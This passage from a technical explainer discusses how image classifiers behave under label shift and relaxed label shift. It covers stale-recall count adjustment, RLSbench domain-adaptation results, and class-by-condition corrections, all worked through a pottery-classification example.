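In an invented example, a class makes up 20% of the images, its recall r is 90% and f is 5%. The network gives the label to 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 5 = 22% of the images, and the formula correctly turns this into 20%. If the appearance of the class then changes and its recall falls to 70%, the network gives the label to only 18% of the images. With the old recall, the formula lowers this to 15.3%, which increases the error from 2 to 4.7 percentage points. It would return 20% only if someone measured the new recall and used it in the formula.

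Adjusting with outdated rates doesn't always make the estimate worse. If the class made up only 2% of the images, false labels would raise the plain count to 6.3%, while the formula with the old recall would give 1.5%, which is much closer. Whether to adjust therefore depends on how common the class is and how far its recall has changed, and neither can be measured from unlabelled images.

In the example, a count of 18% could come from either a true share of 20% with a recall of 70% or a true share of 15.3% with a recall of 90%. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) point out in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* that if class frequencies and appearance can both change in any way, the new accuracy cannot be determined even from unlimited unlabelled images. They show that it can be estimated if only the class frequencies and a few features change, whether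 or not those features are known, provided the remaining features differ enough between the classes. Otherwise, estimating the accuracy requires labelling a sample of the new images.

### Methods for relaxed label shift

Relaxed label shift allows the class frequencies to change freely and the appearance of each class to change a little. Formally, for some measure D of the distance between two distributions and a small number ε,

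D( P_old(x|y), P_new(x|y) ) ≤ ε for every class y.

RLSbench tests methods on 14 datasets of images, text and tables when class frequencies and appearance change together. Garg and colleagues took pairs of datasets with the same classes but different appearance, such as photographs and drawings, and resampled the second dataset to make some classes rarer or more common, which produced 560 pairs. They compared networks trained only on the first dataset with networks that also used unlabelled data from the second, a technique called domain adaptation.

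Most domain adaptation methods helped when class frequencies stayed about the same, but nearly all did worse than no adaptation when the frequencies changed severely. One group of methods trains the network until its features have the same distribution on old and new images. Suppose half of the old pots and 70% of the new ones are bowls, and the rest are cups. The distributions can match only if 20 bowls in every 100 new pots end up with the features of cups.

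A simpler method has a similar weakness. Many CNNs contain normalisation layers, which subtract each feature's average and divide by its standard deviation. Recalculating these two numbers on the new images can compensate for changes such as different lighting. But the average also changes when the proportion of bowls rises, and the recalculated layer then removes part of what distinguishes a bowl from a cup.

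Garg and colleagues combined two known corrections that work with almost any of these methods:

1. Draw equal numbers of old images from every class.
2. Label the new images with the current network and draw equal numbers from every predicted class.
3. Train for one pass through the data with the chosen adaptation method, then return to step 2 with the improved network.
4. At the end, estimate the new class frequencies and correct the network's probabilities for them.

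These corrections often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points when class frequencies changed greatly, and otherwise changed it by less than half a point. On images, the best method overall was FixMatch with these corrections. FixMatch trains the network to give a heavily altered copy of an unlabelled image the same label it confidently gave a lightly altered copy.

The estimators in step 4 strictly require unchanged appearance, and the adjusted counts for plankton were inaccurate because appearance had changed. The estimators probably helped here for two reasons. The gains came mainly from severe changes in class frequency, whereas the plankton days differed mostly in appearance. The networks had also adapted to the new appearance before the frequencies were estimated, which made the estimates more accurate on images. Garg and colleagues still warn that the estimators' success depends on how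 the appearance changes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* found that many estimators that cope with label shift fail under other shifts, and that no method handled all the simulated shifts.

Later work confirms that methods for changed appearance can fail when class frequencies change too. In *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025), networks adapted to corrupted images while classes arrived in uneven bursts. When the bursts were strong, a method called DeYO fell below 20% accuracy on a corrupted version of CIFAR-100. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) found that existing methods for CLIP were fairly stable under label shift but did not use the information in the class frequencies. The best method depended on the kind of shift.

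Another line of work looks for features whose distribution within each class stays the same. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) defines generalised label shift as the case where such features φ(x) exist, although the class frequencies P(y) and the appearance of each class P(x|y) may both change. A pot's proportions could be such features if only the lighting has changed, but breakage changes the proportions too, and it is then less clear which features stay the same. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) reports higher accuracy from correcting for changes in both class frequencies and appearance than from correcting for appearance alone.

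Unlabelled images can also help without guessing their classes. *Self-Supervised Pretraining for Fine-Grained Plankton Recognition* (2025) pre-trained a network to fill in hidden parts of plankton images. With few labelled images, this worked better than standard ImageNet pre-training, and adding unlabelled images from the new dataset improved the results further. This looks safer for a small collection than step 2 above, where a network trained on four pots per class would have to supply the labels.

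### When one class is both commoner and more often broken

RLSbench changes the class frequencies by resampling, so when a class becomes more common, its objects are no more likely to be damaged than before. In a real delivery, a class can become more common and its objects more often damaged at the same time. The next example applies accuracies from the pottery study (Inception v3 with the best synthetic pre-training) to an invented delivery of 100 pots.

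| | Dr18 | Dr27 |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 20 pots, 90% correct | 16 pots, 92% correct |
| Damaged | 60 pots, 60% correct | 4 pots, 69% correct |

In the museum, overall recall was 81% for Dr18 and 87% for Dr27. For 80 Dr18 pots and 20 Dr27 pots, these recalls give an expected accuracy of about 82%, so the new frequencies seem harmless. However, adding up the four cells of the table gives an accuracy of only about 71%. The expected-accuracy test would correctly attribute the 11-point difference to a change in the appearance of the classes.

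The table shows that damaged Dr18 pots are no harder to recognise than they were in the museum, but they are more common. Three quarters of the Dr18 pots are damaged, compared with about 30% in the museum. To check for a shift like this, one can repeat the expected-accuracy test with a separate recall for each combination of class and condition. If the prediction matches the measured accuracy, the mix of conditions explains the loss. If the measured accuracy is still lower, something else has changed, such as the light or the kind of damage.

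Such a shift can leave overall class frequencies unchanged. *A generalized approach to label shift* (Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2025) describes a disease that affects 20% of younger and 40% of older people in one population, and 10% and 50% in another. If both age groups are equally large, the overall rate is 30% in both populations, so a test for label shift does not detect the change.

Their solution is to correct the probabilities separately for each condition z. If photographs of each class in each condition look the same as before, the new posterior is proportional to

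p(y|x,z) × q(y|z) / p(y|z),

where p(y|z) and q(y|z) are the old and new shares of class y among objects in condition z. Suppose the network had equal numbers of both forms to train on in each condition, and gives a pot 60% for Dr27 and 40% for Dr18. If the pot is damaged, the delivery's counts of 4 and 60 turn this into 91% for Dr18. If it is undamaged, the counts of 16 and 20 give 55% for Dr27. A correction with the overall frequencies would call both pots Dr18.

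This suits pottery because anyone can see whether a pot is badly damaged without knowing its form. The new shares are harder to obtain. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk estimate them from unlabelled data with a version of expectation-maximisation, and in tests on artificial and hospital data their method classified better than corrections for plain label shift. With a small collection, the method would have to estimate twice as many shares from the same few pots, so having a specialist identify separate random samples of damaged and undamaged pots would be more reliable.

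Uneven damage across classes can also distort what the network learns. If all four Dr18 training pots are broken and all four Dr36 pots are intact, class and condition are confounded, so the network can separate the two forms by broken edges alone. This shortcut would also give high accuracy on a test set with the same pattern. Only damaged Dr36 pots and undamaged Dr18 pots can reveal the problem, and a table of class by condition shows whether the collection has any.

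The museum's table includes no damaged Dr35 pots and almost no damaged Dr24–25 or Dr37 pots. The recall for damaged Dr35 pots is therefore unknown, and more photographs of the other pots won't change that.

The training set should contain the same proportion of damaged pots in every class. If there are too few pots for this, simulated breaks or erased patches can make up some of the shortfall, but they must be equally common in all classes. If only the Dr35 photographs had erased patches, the network could learn to recognise Dr35 by the patches.
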